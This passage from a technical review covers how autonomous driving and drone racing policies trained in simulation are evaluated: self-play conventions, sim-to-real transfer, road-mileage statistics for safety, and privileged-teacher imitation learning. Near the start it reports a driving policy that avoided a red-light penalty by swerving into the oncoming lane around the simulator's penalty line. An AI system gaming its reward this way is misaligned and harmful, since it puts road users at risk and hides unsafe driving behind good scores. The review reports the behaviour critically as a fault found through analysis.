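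About 84 per cent of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers examined came from a difference in rules. The car had crossed the line before the light turned red, which their simulator allowed but CARLA did not. The other 16 per cent came from a loophole in their simulator, which represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised the policy for crossing it. The policy avoided the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane and driving around the end of the line.

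The policies' behaviour at junctions was more surprising. In 63 test scenes on the Tartu map, a car on a main road met one on a side road that had a stop line. There were no collisions, but in 59 per cent of cases the car on the main road gave way to the one that should have waited. When the researchers hid the stop lines, the behaviour changed in only one scene. The copies had developed their own convention for who goes first, apparently without using the stop lines. Human drivers don't share that convention, so a policy that relies on the main-road driver slowing down could score perfectly in self-play and still cause a crash on real roads in Tartu.

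Supporters of scale can fairly reply that each of these networks was about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's, and that the two had 630 and 57 years of driving experience, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. Gigaflow also ran very few red lights, although Sisask and colleagues believe it used much the same reward, and they cannot explain the difference. More training might therefore fix some of these faults. It seems less likely to close the red-light loophole, since a better-trained policy would gain at least as much reward by using it. Sisask and colleagues propose more careful rewards and some learning from human driving, as well as larger models. They have not yet put a policy in a car, and say that they would first have to train it with blocked views and detection errors.

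Other work gives stronger evidence that training at scale helps, at least within one kind of data. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained a small policy on thousands of recorded Waymo scenes. It reached its goal 99.84 per cent of the time in those scenes and 99.81 per cent of the time in 10,000 new ones, so it had clearly not just memorised the training set. But the new scenes came from the same dataset and ran in the same simulator.

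Changing the kind of scene has a larger effect. Wu and colleagues compared driving programs on nuPlan's ordinary scenes and on InterPlan, which rewrites nuPlan scenes to include roadworks, accident sites and people crossing where they shouldn't. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, scored 92.13 on nuPlan and 42 on InterPlan. TerraZero, which trains by self-play among randomly placed cones, crashed cars and jaywalkers, scored 94.19 and 70.87. Wu and colleagues attribute its lead on InterPlan to training scenes that resemble the test. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. Its policy scored 0.631 on a test of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic when pedestrians, cyclists and cars each had their own ways of moving and their own rewards, and 0.604 when they did not.

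Variation in simulation helps a policy handle the kinds of differences the simulator's programmers thought to include. Gigaflow, for example, has no setting for a blocked view, so a policy can train in it for a trillion steps without encountering one.

### Swift, a policy that left the simulator

One remedy is to measure how reality differs from the simulator and add those differences to the simulation. Vladlen Koltun, a co-author of the Gigaflow work, had already helped do this with a racing drone. *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an earlier attempt that shows the difficulty of transfer. A physical drone directed to follow a path from a simulation-trained policy reached 60 km/h but strayed far from the path.

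*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous drone that races through a series of square gates using only its own camera, motion sensors and computer. Swift has separate parts for perception and control. The perception part estimates the drone's movement from camera images and motion sensors. It also uses a neural network to find the corners of the gates in the image, then calculates the drone's position using a map of the track. A filter combines the two estimates, and the control part, a small policy network, turns the result into commands for thrust and rotation.

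After training the policy in simulation, the researchers used real flights to correct the simulator. They flew the drone around the real track while a motion-capture system, a set of fixed external cameras, recorded its true position. The policy steered using the motion-capture data, but the drone also recorded the position estimated from its own sensors. The difference between the two positions was the perception error at each moment.

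These errors varied randomly, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that gives the typical error and its spread for different parts of the flight. Errors in the simulated physics were more regular, so the simulator corrected them using the most similar moments in the recorded flights. The policy then trained further in the corrected simulator, where its position estimates were wrong in the same places and by about the same amounts as on the track.

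This taught the policy where its perception was poor, which adding the same random noise everywhere would not have done. Its reward also included a bonus for keeping the next gate in view, so it learned to fly in ways that improved its perception.

Swift then raced three human champions over three laps, winning 15 of 25 races and setting the fastest time by half a second. Kaufmann and colleagues also compared it with older methods that plan a path in advance. Some of these matched or beat Swift when given perfect knowledge of the drone's position and simplified physics, but their performance collapsed under realistic errors, so the idealized results did not predict which method would do best in realistic conditions.

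Swift could fail if the lighting changed the look of the track, and it could not carry on after a crash as a human pilot can. It also had no information about its opponent.

### The races of 2025 and 2026

Swift's method depended on a motion-capture system at the track. The April 2025 race in Abu Dhabi banned any such help and gave every autonomous team the same drone with a single camera. A team from Delft University of Technology won. ESA (2025), whose laboratory had helped develop the team's control method, called the win the first time an autonomous drone had beaten human champions in an international competition.

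In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe a neural network with three layers of 64 neurons that took the drone's estimated state and sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. The team trained it entirely in simulation, varying most of the drone's physical properties by 40 or 50 per cent in either direction. After a crash or repair, they could correct the camera's angle by comparing the gates' positions in the images with their expected positions on the map. The drone covered two laps of 11 gates in 16.56 seconds, reached 100 km/h and knocked out three human world champions, although neither drone in the final recorded a time.

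Bahnam and colleagues also flew each of their networks 100 times in simulation to check how well the simulator predicted the real flights. Average simulated times closely matched the real ones. Simulated crash rates were less reliable, because the simulator did not properly model the errors in vision-based position estimates that sometimes caused real crashes. A racing team can tolerate that gap, but it is a bigger problem when judging whether a car is safe, because the crash rate is then the most important result.

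Drones have also flown using more of the raw image. *SkyDreamer* (2025) describes a policy that turns pixel-level input into motor commands and flew a drone at up to 21 metres per second.

At the next Abu Dhabi championship, in January 2026, TII Racing's drone set the fastest autonomous lap, at 12.032 seconds (Bernama, *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI*). But the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat TII's drone in the best-of-nine final after the drone made a mistake (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*).

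### What makes a racetrack easier than a street

In some respects, racing a drone is harder than driving a car. The drone flies near the limit of what its motors can do, its camera images blur, and in MonoRace's fastest turns the forces exceeded what its motion sensors could measure. These races are therefore strong evidence that control learned in simulation can transfer to a physical machine. They are weaker evidence that perception transfers, because a racing drone mainly has to work out where it is, and the gates make this much easier.

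A gate's size, shape and position are known. If its opening is 1.5 metres wide and the camera has a focal length of 500 pixels, a gate that appears 100 pixels wide is 500 × 1.5 / 100, or 7.5 metres away. A car's software cannot calculate the distance to an unfamiliar vehicle this way, because it does not know the vehicle's exact width. If the vehicle might be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.5 metres wide and appears 100 pixels wide, it could be anywhere from 8 to 12.5 metres away. The software also has to detect objects in the street that are not on any map before it can measure them.

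A track is also small enough to measure. Kaufmann and colleagues recorded Swift's errors on the track where it would race, and they say these errors depend on the environment, the drone, the track and the sensors. A car company would need error models that also hold on streets and in weather it has not measured.

Drone races also lack the traffic found on roads. Four of Swift's ten defeats came from collisions with its opponent, which it had no information about. The Delft drone won three of the four events in Abu Dhabi in 2025, but came third when four drones flew together, because it had no way to avoid the others. The team won the multi-drone event in 2026, according to MEA Tech Watch's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), so performance around other drones can improve quickly. Still, all the drones in a race fly in the same direction through the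 same gates, which is much simpler than a junction with cyclists and pedestrians.

Short laps also make failures easier to accept. The most reliable of the Delft networks succeeded in 88.4 per cent of 43 flights, each lasting about half a minute or less, and most of the failures came from development work or faulty hardware. That is an excellent record for a racing drone, but a car that failed on one trip in nine would be useless. In the 2025 time trial, each team had 15 minutes on the track and only its fastest run counted, whereas a car's safety record includes every trip.

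## The view that only driving on real roads can show how safe a system is

In 2025, crashes on American roads killed 1.10 people per 100 million miles driven, or about one per 91 million miles, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. A car ten times as deadly as the average would still have about a 90 per cent chance of driving a million miles without killing anyone, so completing a few hundred benchmark routes without a fatal crash provides almost no evidence about its death rate.

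On this view, longer benchmarks would not solve the problem, because somebody has to decide what goes into them. Driving on real roads exposes a system to every situation as often as it really occurs, including those no engineer has imagined, and the record of deaths and injuries covers all of them.

### Situations that nobody listed

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has made this argument for years. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a 2018 talk at a NASA workshop, he warned that simulation "only tests things you have thought of", and he said the same of closed tracks.

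Koopman illustrated the problem with two imaginary cars. Each drives a billion test miles and meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average. One car can meet 100 kinds of surprise, each of which turns up about ten times in the test, so with luck its engineers fix them all. The other can meet 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once every 100 billion miles. It meets about 1,000 surprises in the test, nearly all of different kinds, so fixing them all removes only 1 per cent of the kinds and raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

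A thousand surprises in the billion miles give a precise failure rate for that car, even though the engineers have never seen 99 per cent of the ways it can fail. A test built from a list of scenarios could not produce that number. But the miles hardly improve the car, so the example also counts against driving until something fails and then fixing it, which *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) calls "drive/fail/fix".

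A situation can be new to a driving system even when every object in it is familiar. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. A car should stop for both, but it should drive on once the pedestrian has crossed, and wait for the worker to turn the sign. Any decent training set includes people, poles and stop signs, but perhaps not this combination. Koopman's team also found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones. A test that gives the system the exact positions of people and objects, instead of requiring it to detect them, could not have exposed this fault.

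In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) describe the same difficulty as "seemingly endless low-probability safety-critical driving scenarios" that remain after millions of test miles.

Tesla collects data from its customers' cars. In January 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that safe driving without supervision would take "roughly 10 billion miles of training data" because "reality has a super long tail of complexity", as CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) reports. He was replying to a post about the gap between technology demonstrations and real products, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Elon Musk*. By May the fleet had passed 10 billion miles, but Carscoops reported that Tesla had still not delivered an unsupervised version. Musk's figure is an estimate of how much experience a system needs to learn, not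 a measure of safety, since a fleet could reach it with any number of crashes.

Koopman doesn't think road miles alone are enough to show that a system is safe. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he criticizes companies for "declaring victory on safety" before they have enough data on deaths. He also argues that a car that blocks a fire engine or passes a stopped school bus has a safety problem even if nobody gets hurt.

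### How many miles without a death

Suppose a system causes deaths at a true rate of *r* per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when *r* is small. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5 per cent:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

If a system's true death rate were higher than 3/n per mile, it would have less than a one in 20 chance of driving n miles without a death. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 per cent upper bound. To bring that bound down to the American death rate for 2025, which was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the system would have to drive 3 / (1.10 × 10⁻⁸), or about 273 million, miles without a death.

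*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, used the same reasoning to arrive at 275 million miles. Driving that far would take 100 cars 12.5 years, running day and night at 25 miles per hour. The two mileage figures are close because the death rate in 2025 was almost the same as the 1.09 the report used for 2013, although it had risen to 1.38 in 2021.

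NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for January to June 2026, which would raise the requirement to 294 million miles. But the full-year rate is a better standard because American roads are usually less deadly in the first half of the year.

Where the car drives makes more difference. Massachusetts had an estimated 0.57 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, and Arizona had 1.50. A system would therefore need to drive about 526 million miles without a death to show that it matches the Massachusetts average, but only 200 million to show that it matches Arizona's. Koopman adds that a fair comparison must also allow for the weather, the type of road and the age of the vehicles.

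All these figures assume no deaths. After one death, the upper bound on the death rate rises from about 3/n to 4.74/n, and the distance needed to bring that bound down to the national rate rises from 273 million to 431 million miles. Waymo had completed just over 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, which is less than either distance.

Tesla's customers were covering 29 million miles a day with its system in May 2026, enough to pass 273 million in under ten days. However, a human supervised those miles and could take over at any moment, so a clean record would reflect the performance of both the car and the human. Kalra and Paddock describe how, after a takeover in testing, developers work out what the car would have done without one. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, warn that such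 reconstructions depend on a model and may not be definitive. A record of supervised road driving may therefore rest partly on simulation.

### Proving an improvement

A clean record of 273 million miles would show only that the system is probably no worse than the average driver. Showing that it is better takes far more. If *h* is the human death rate and *λ* is the system's lower rate, Kalra and Paddock calculate the miles needed as

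n = λ × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (h − λ)²

The 1.645 limits the risk of declaring a nonexistent improvement to 5 per cent, and the 0.842 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The formula squares the difference between the two rates, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the miles needed.

For a system 20 per cent safer than the 2025 average, *λ* is 0.88 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile and *n* is about 11.2 billion miles. Over that distance, the system would still be involved in about 99 deaths. For a system only 5 per cent safer, Kalra and Paddock estimate 215 billion miles, which would take their 100 cars nearly 10,000 years.

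Their results for less serious events are much more manageable:

| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

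Deaths are much rarer than crashes, so a fleet of a few thousand cars can show whether a system crashes less often than human drivers long before it can show whether the system kills people less often. A lower crash rate is good evidence of a lower death rate, but not proof, because a system might avoid thousands of parking scrapes and still fail to detect a pedestrian on an unlit road.

### What a software update does to old miles

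The calculation also assumes that the same system drove all the miles. Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars would need 12.5 years to finish, and no developer would leave its software unchanged for that long. Koopman points out that every software update, change of equipment or move into a new area can make past results less predictive of future ones. An update that fixes many faults may also introduce one that is worse than all of them.

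On a strict view, road testing must start again from zero after each software update. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that test miles support a claim about reliability only if the same version of the software drove them. It adds that carrying over evidence from earlier versions is probably infeasible for machine-learned components, because engineers cannot explain what such a component has learned and so cannot tell what an update left unchanged.

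Starting from zero throws away a lot of information. Conservative Bayesian inference is a cautious way to keep some of it. An assessor states a few beliefs, such as being 99 per cent sure that the new version is no worse than the old one. The assessor then calculates how confident they can be that the system is safe under the least favourable assumptions that fit those beliefs. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, used this approach to show that strong evidence of safety gathered before road testing can reduce the miles required.

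*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates how much more driving a car needs after an update. In its example, an assessor already has some confidence in the car, so 69 million miles without a death are enough to support RAND's standard of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The new version needs no further miles if the assessor is certain that it is no worse than the old one, but about 19 million if the assessor is 99 per cent certain. At 80 per cent, the old miles help so little that the assessor might as well test the new version from scratch. One per cent of doubt adds so many miles because the calculation has to be based on the worst case consistent with that doubt.

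*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a car that moves from winter to summer driving with its software unchanged. When the assessor is 90 per cent sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide about as much evidence as 120 in summer. Further winter driving adds less and less evidence about summer. The paper leaves software updates to later work.

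### How simulation can reduce the miles

Kalra and Paddock wrote that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and called for other methods, including simulation, to supplement road tests. Their figures are nevertheless often used to argue for more road driving. If developers cannot drive a billion miles before releasing a system, insisting on road evidence alone means releasing it without knowing its death rate.

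A simulator can repeat a rare event many times. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van once in 100,000 miles of driving. Engineers can simulate that moment 1,000 times, and if the car hits the pedestrian twice, the estimated rate is 2/1,000 × 1/100,000, or one collision in 50 million miles. Road testing would take about 50 million miles to produce one such collision. Kodiak, a self-driving truck company, considers brute-force testing infeasible even in simulation, so its engineers built a program called BreakPoint that searches for simulated situations in which the truck fails.

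The saving depends on knowing how often pedestrians really step out, and on the simulated car hitting them about as often as a real one would. The simulator cannot establish either by itself. Salako and Muhammad note that methods of this kind typically need a validated simulator or very detailed data. The calculation also covers only a situation somebody thought of, the pedestrian behind the van.

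### Sim2Val

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can use an inaccurate simulator, as long as its results rise and fall with those on the road. Engineers drive the real car through *n* situations and measure something in each, such as the closest distance to another vehicle. They then rebuild the same situations in a simulator and repeat the measurement, which gives *n* pairs of results. Finally, they run *k* more situations in simulation only.

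Call the road measurement *F* and the simulated one *G*. The estimate of the road average is

average of F + β × (average of G in the extra runs − average of G in the pairs)

The part in brackets corrects for luck. Suppose the closest distance averages 10.6 metres in 100 road drives and 10.5 metres in their simulated copies, but 9.5 metres in 10,000 extra simulated runs. The 100 road situations were apparently easier than usual, so the true road average is probably below 10.6. With β at 0.9, the estimate becomes 10.6 + 0.9 × (9.5 − 10.5), or 9.7 metres. If the simulator made every gap half a metre too wide, the error would appear in both simulated averages and cancel out.

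The uncertainty of this estimate depends on β. Write σ_F and σ_G for the standard deviations of the two measurements and ρ for their correlation, which is 1 if they rise and fall in perfect step and 0 if they are unrelated. The pairs and the extra runs are independent, so their variances add:

variance = (σ_F² − 2βρσ_Fσ_G + β²σ_G²) / n + β²σ_G² / k

When simulated runs are plentiful, *k* is very large and the last term vanishes. The rest is smallest when β = ρσ_F/σ_G. Substituting that value gives

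variance = (σ_F² − 2ρ²σ_F² + ρ²σ_F²) / n = (1 − ρ²) × σ_F² / n

Road drives alone would give a variance of σ_F²/n, so using the simulator multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². With only k extra simulator runs, the smallest possible factor is 1 − ρ² × k/(k + n), which is always somewhat larger than 1 − ρ².

In the example, suppose both standard deviations are 4 metres and ρ is 0.9. The 100 road drives alone give a standard error of 4/√100, or 0.4 metres. Adding 10,000 extra simulated runs cuts the variance to about a fifth and the standard error to 0.18 metres. Getting the same precision from road drives alone would take about 500 of them.

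Luo and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of pairs, only one of which involved real driving. They paired those road drives with copies in a simulator that rebuilds recorded scenes, using the same driving policy in both. At junctions, 138 pairs and 781 extra simulated runs reduced the variance of the closest-distance estimate by 82.9 per cent. Without the simulator, they would have needed 807 road drives for the same precision. On curved roads, with 75 pairs, the reduction was 69.5 per cent. Because the correlation between road and simulated results at junctions was 0.995, many more simulated runs could in theory have brought the reduction there to about 99 per cent.

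Each nuPlan pair matched an open-loop simulation result with a closed-loop one, which takes more computation. The open-loop result represented a simulator test and the closed-loop result a road test. In scenes near long vehicles, the method cut the number of closed-loop runs needed from 715 to 350. This demonstrates the statistical method but provides no evidence about real roads.

The remaining pairs came from a real four-legged robot and a simulation of it. Luo and colleagues measured how accurately the robot followed speed commands, and the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.07. Under the formula, a correlation that weak can reduce the variance by at most half a per cent. The actual reduction was about 0.3 per cent, so the 400 extra simulated runs saved no real tests. Training a small network to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command raised the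 correlation to 0.62, but this used 50 of the 200 pairs, and the variance fell by only about 6 per cent.

If engineers choose β from the pairs, using a weak simulator therefore wastes little more than the effort of running it. However, they cannot know the correlation without driving the real vehicle, and updating the car or the simulator may change it.

Deaths are harder to estimate with this method than distances. Luo and colleagues estimate averages, and acknowledge that an average can hide rare dangerous failures. If *F* is 1 for a drive that kills someone and 0 otherwise, it would almost certainly be 0 in all 138 junction drives, so engineers could not calculate its correlation with anything. They could use near misses instead, but would then need evidence that near misses predict deaths. The method also assumes that the road drives and simulated runs are drawn from the same mix of situations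 that the car will face in use. A simulator that rebuilds recorded scenes cannot include kinds of events that no car has recorded.

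## What is lost when exact state is replaced by a camera view

A simulator can give one driving program the exact state of a street and another only a camera's view of it. If both drive the same routes, the gap between their scores roughly measures how much the first program's performance depends on information it would not have on a real road. Some of that information could not come from any sensor, and a program has to learn to extract the rest from the image.

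Much of the evidence comes from the training method that LEAD examined. In this method, a program that relies on sensors is trained using one that has access to exact state, and it can learn that program's overconfidence.

### A teacher with exact state

A network that learns to drive from recordings of an expert has to learn to see and to act at the same time, guided only by the path the expert took. *Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) splits the task into two stages.

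They first trained a teacher in CARLA. At each step it received its own speed, a command such as "turn left", and an overhead map of an area 64 metres square. The map had separate layers for the road, lane boundaries, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights of each colour. The teacher produced a short series of points for the car to drive through. It learned to place them by imitating about four hours of driving by a hand-coded autopilot.

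They then trained a student, which received the same speed and command but had the image from one forward-facing camera instead of the map. Its training minimised

average of | P(student's points) − teacher's points |

where P converts points in the image to points on the ground. Once trained, the student drove without the map or the teacher.

A recorded drive contains one action for each moment, whereas a teacher can supply an action for any situation, including one where the student has drifted towards the kerb. It can also supply points for all four commands, so the student can learn from a single image both how to turn left and how to go straight on. These two kinds of extra training account for nearly all of the method's success. In a new town and new weather, a network that directly imitated the autopilot completed 20 per cent of routes. A student whose teacher provided neither kind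 of extra training completed 16 per cent. The figure rose to 64 per cent when the teacher corrected the student's own driving, to 96 per cent when it supplied points for every command, and to 100 per cent with both.

According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, the method became influential because the student's training can use the simulator's detailed record, but the trained student needs only sensor data.

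Chen and colleagues also compared the two programs in a newer version of CARLA, in a town where neither had trained. These are the percentages of routes they completed in time and without a serious collision:

| Traffic | Teacher, familiar weather | Teacher, new weather | Student, familiar weather | Student, new weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Regular | 95 | 93 | 94 | 62 |
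| Dense | 46 | 45 | 51 | 39 |

New weather barely changed the teacher's scores because its map does not include weather. The student lost 30 points even on empty roads, where no traffic could have been hidden from it, so it must have misread a road in plain view. In an older version of CARLA with different graphics, the student lost at most four points to new weather, so the size of the loss depends heavily on how the simulator draws the scene.

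Better perception could not have helped much in dense traffic. The teacher finished fewer than half of those routes even with exact state, and the student did about as well in familiar weather.

### Driving from a predicted map

Chen and colleagues also tried a seemingly simpler approach, in which one network predicts the map from the camera image and another drives from that map. The predicted maps were quite good on recorded images. But once the system was driving, views only slightly unlike those in its training data produced wrong maps, and the driving network failed. The system completed between 30 and 39 per cent of routes, depending on the town and weather, while the student completed all of them.

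The researchers then collected new training data, pushing the car off course in a fifth of the frames. That raised the result to between 58 and 65 per cent. The driving network had already been trained on predicted maps, but mostly on accurate ones, because the original training images came from an expert who stayed in the middle of the lane.

Özsüer, Akgün and Güney (2023) found a similar problem in *Privileged to Predicted* with a policy that learned by trial and error in CARLA. Their networks for predicting a view from above were trained on recorded data and did not generalise to the situations the policy encountered while learning. They also found that the policy depended heavily on parts of the exact state other than the positions of road users, such as the desired route and the zones where it had to stop.

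Perception networks have improved a lot since 2019, so we can infer little about current systems from these percentages. But they show why a perception system's accuracy on recorded images can be a poor guide to how well a planner will drive with it.

### Lessons that a student cannot use

By 2025 the best teachers in CARLA drove almost perfectly on short routes, while their students had stopped improving well below that level. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that this gap came from the teachers, and identified three mismatches between what a teacher and its student receive.

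The teacher has exact state, so it reacts to road users that the student's sensors cannot detect. Suppose a row of parked vans hides a pedestrian who is about to step out on one drive in 50. The teacher stops on that drive and passes at 10 metres per second on the other 49, but the student's images are the same every time. A student trained to minimise squared error will learn the average speed, 9.8 metres per second. If the training minimises absolute error, as in the formula above, the student will learn the median, 10. A careful driver might pass the vans at 6 metres per second on every drive, but the teacher never does this, so the student has no example to copy.

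*Uncertainty.* The teacher's measurements are exact, hence the narrow gaps described earlier.

The teacher follows a detailed line along its intended route, while the student gets only a single target point some way ahead. When that point was in the next lane, the student often steered straight for it and ignored the traffic. An ordinary satnav could supply more of the route, so this mismatch is unrelated to vision.

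Nguyen and colleagues dealt with the first two by restricting the teacher, a rule-based program called PDM-Lite. The new version, LEAD, brakes more cautiously, as described earlier, and ignores road users outside the student's camera view, allowing for their size, the weather and the time of day. It responds only to traffic lights in the camera's frame. Because speed-limit signs are often out of sight, it drives no faster than the lower of the posted limit and the usual speed of nearby vehicles.

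They then trained the same student network, which uses cameras and lidar, on equal amounts of driving by each teacher in the same places. Afterwards they worked on the third mismatch, first by changing how the network takes in its target point and then by giving it three points instead of one. Each student's Driving Score is an average over three separately trained copies:

| Driver | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
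|---|---|---|
| Student of the original teacher | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Student of the restricted teacher | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Same, with the target point taken in differently | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Same, with three target points | 42.1 | 89.3 |
| Original teacher | 73 | 97.0 |
| Restricted teacher | 73 | 96.8 |

The two teachers score almost the same, so the student improved because it could now find the reasons for the teacher's actions in its own sensor data, not because it copied a better driver. The improvement closed nearly a quarter of the 50-point gap between student and teacher on Longest6 v2. The experiment changed visibility and uncertainty together, so it cannot show which mattered more.

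The changes to the target point added another eight points on Longest6 v2, and on Bench2Drive they helped more than restricting the teacher did. So the gap between a teacher and its student is not due only to what sensors miss.

A later comparison shows more clearly what cameras lack. Nguyen and colleagues trained an improved student on 73 hours of driving with different sets of sensors. On Longest6 v2, it scored 43 with cameras alone, 52 with cameras and either lidar or radar, and 54 with all three. Adding direct measurements of distance or speed thus raised the score by about nine points. With a larger network and a different arrangement of cameras, the student reached 62.

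### Why Bench2Drive hardly changed

Restricting the teacher raised the student's score by 11.5 points on Longest6 v2 and 1.4 on Bench2Drive. Most of that difference probably comes from route length. Routes are about 2 kilometres in Longest6 v2 and 150 metres in Bench2Drive, and because penalties multiply, faults build up over a long route.

To see how much length matters, assume that a student keeps a constant fraction *q* of its score for each kilometre it drives. Its score over *L* kilometres is then

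score = 100 × q^L

A score of 22.5 over 2 kilometres means that *q* is about 0.47, and a score of 34.1 means that it is about 0.58. Over 0.15 kilometres, the same two students would score 89 and 92, so route length alone would shrink a rise of 11.5 points to about three. This estimate is crude, because students also fail to finish some long routes and every Bench2Drive route contains a staged hazard. The staged hazards may be why the real scores were lower.

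The small gain on Bench2Drive is therefore weak evidence that hidden information doesn't matter. Its Driving Score also penalises failures only partly. A drive with one vehicle collision can still score 60, whereas the benchmark's success rate counts only drives without any infraction. The best student had a Driving Score of 95.2, close to the restricted teacher's 96.8, but it failed on 13 per cent of routes, compared with 3 per cent for the teacher.

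Nguyen and colleagues ran the improved student on a harder test, with routes averaging 12.4 kilometres in a town it had not trained in and about 100 staged situations per route. The student scored 4.0 on a version of the Driving Score that adjusts for distance, compared with 58.5 for the original teacher. After training in that town, the student scored 14.7.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap in their results to imitation itself. The student learns from drives that stay on the route, so it gets little practice at returning to the route after a mistake, and its mistakes compound. A student with perfect perception might have the same weakness.

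### Learning from drawn camera views

Training a driver from images without a teacher keeps it from inheriting a teacher's habits. Training from images used to be too slow for self-play, which needs billions of steps. Yin and colleagues made it practical with Pictura, a simulator that draws about two million small images a second on one graphics processor.

Three policies each trained by self-play for 50 billion steps, with the same recipe and networks of matched size. The first received the full exact state, as Gigaflow did. The second received a reduced state, without other road users' speeds or the car's own offset and angle from its lane. The third received four 96-by-54-pixel camera images, plus the car's own speed and similar measurements.

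The familiar test consisted of five-minute drives on the CARLA maps used in training. The unfamiliar one used road layouts, starting positions and destinations from recorded Waymo drives, which Pictura redrew in its own style. In both, the policy being tested controlled all the moving vehicles.

| Result | Full exact state | Reduced exact state | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Familiar maps, normal traffic* | | | |
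| Share of vehicles with an at-fault collision | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.060 |
| Share that left the road | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| Share that ran a red light | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.058 |
| Destinations reached per vehicle | 15.4 | 12.8 | 11.2 |
| *Unfamiliar layouts, full traffic* | | | |
| Share of vehicles with an at-fault collision | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.006 |
| Share that left the road | 0.067 | 0.143 | 0.014 |
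| Share that reached their destination | 72% | 59% | 86% |

On familiar maps, the camera policy stayed on the road as well as the others but was more dangerous around other vehicles. The raw collision figures slightly understate this difference because the camera policy also completed less driving. The two policies with lists had about the same number of collisions per destination reached, and the camera policy had nearly twice as many.

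The camera policy's worst problem was red lights. Yin and colleagues suggest that this is because a traffic light covers only a few pixels, while the exact-state lists give its colour exactly, even from far away. That is plausible, but when they trained other camera policies for shorter runs, at resolutions from 32 by 18 to 384 by 216 pixels, the safety measures stayed roughly stable. Sharper images should have helped more if tiny traffic lights were the whole explanation. All five measures were still improving overall when the main training run ended, so more training may close some of the gap.

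On unfamiliar layouts, the policy with the reduced list did worst, although it had less privileged information than the policy with the full list. The reversal on these layouts therefore isn't good evidence that exact state makes a driver worse at generalising. Yin and colleagues conclude that the form of the input made the difference. Pictura draws CARLA and Waymo streets in the same colours and shapes, whereas the lists contain raw measurements, such as lane spacing, that differ between the two sources.

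Part of the trouble came from how the maps divide roads. The CARLA maps store roads in pieces of at most 10 metres, but some pieces in the Waymo maps are about 100 metres long. The lists describe each piece by its midpoint and length, so the edge of the road right beside the car could appear as a point tens of metres away. The researchers cut the long pieces into 5-metre ones, which worked best of the lengths they tried, but the policies that used lists still left the road far more often than the camera policy. Gigaflow also drove from lists and did well on the same collection of Waymo scenes, though in a shorter test with different traffic, so lists can evidently transfer when the conversion is good.

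The unfamiliar layouts also had no traffic lights, so they did not test the camera policy's greatest weakness. Pictura's images have no texture, lighting or sensor noise. The experiment therefore measures what a driver loses by seeing the road from a viewpoint, where sightlines can be blocked and distant objects look small, but not the further losses that a real camera image would add.

### Hidden road users and blind corners

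After their test with deleted road users, Yin and colleagues froze a scene and moved an artificial pedestrian along a path that passed behind a vehicle. The camera policy's braking response peaked at about 20 metres, where the pedestrian was fully visible, and fell to zero when the pedestrian was hidden again. The exact-state policy's chance of braking kept changing while the pedestrian was hidden.

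This counts in the camera policy's favour, because it shows that the policy responds only to what its cameras can see. But it uses only the current images, so someone who has just walked behind a van no longer affects how it drives. A human driver would remember them, and the camera-based Gran Turismo program described earlier had a memory for this purpose.

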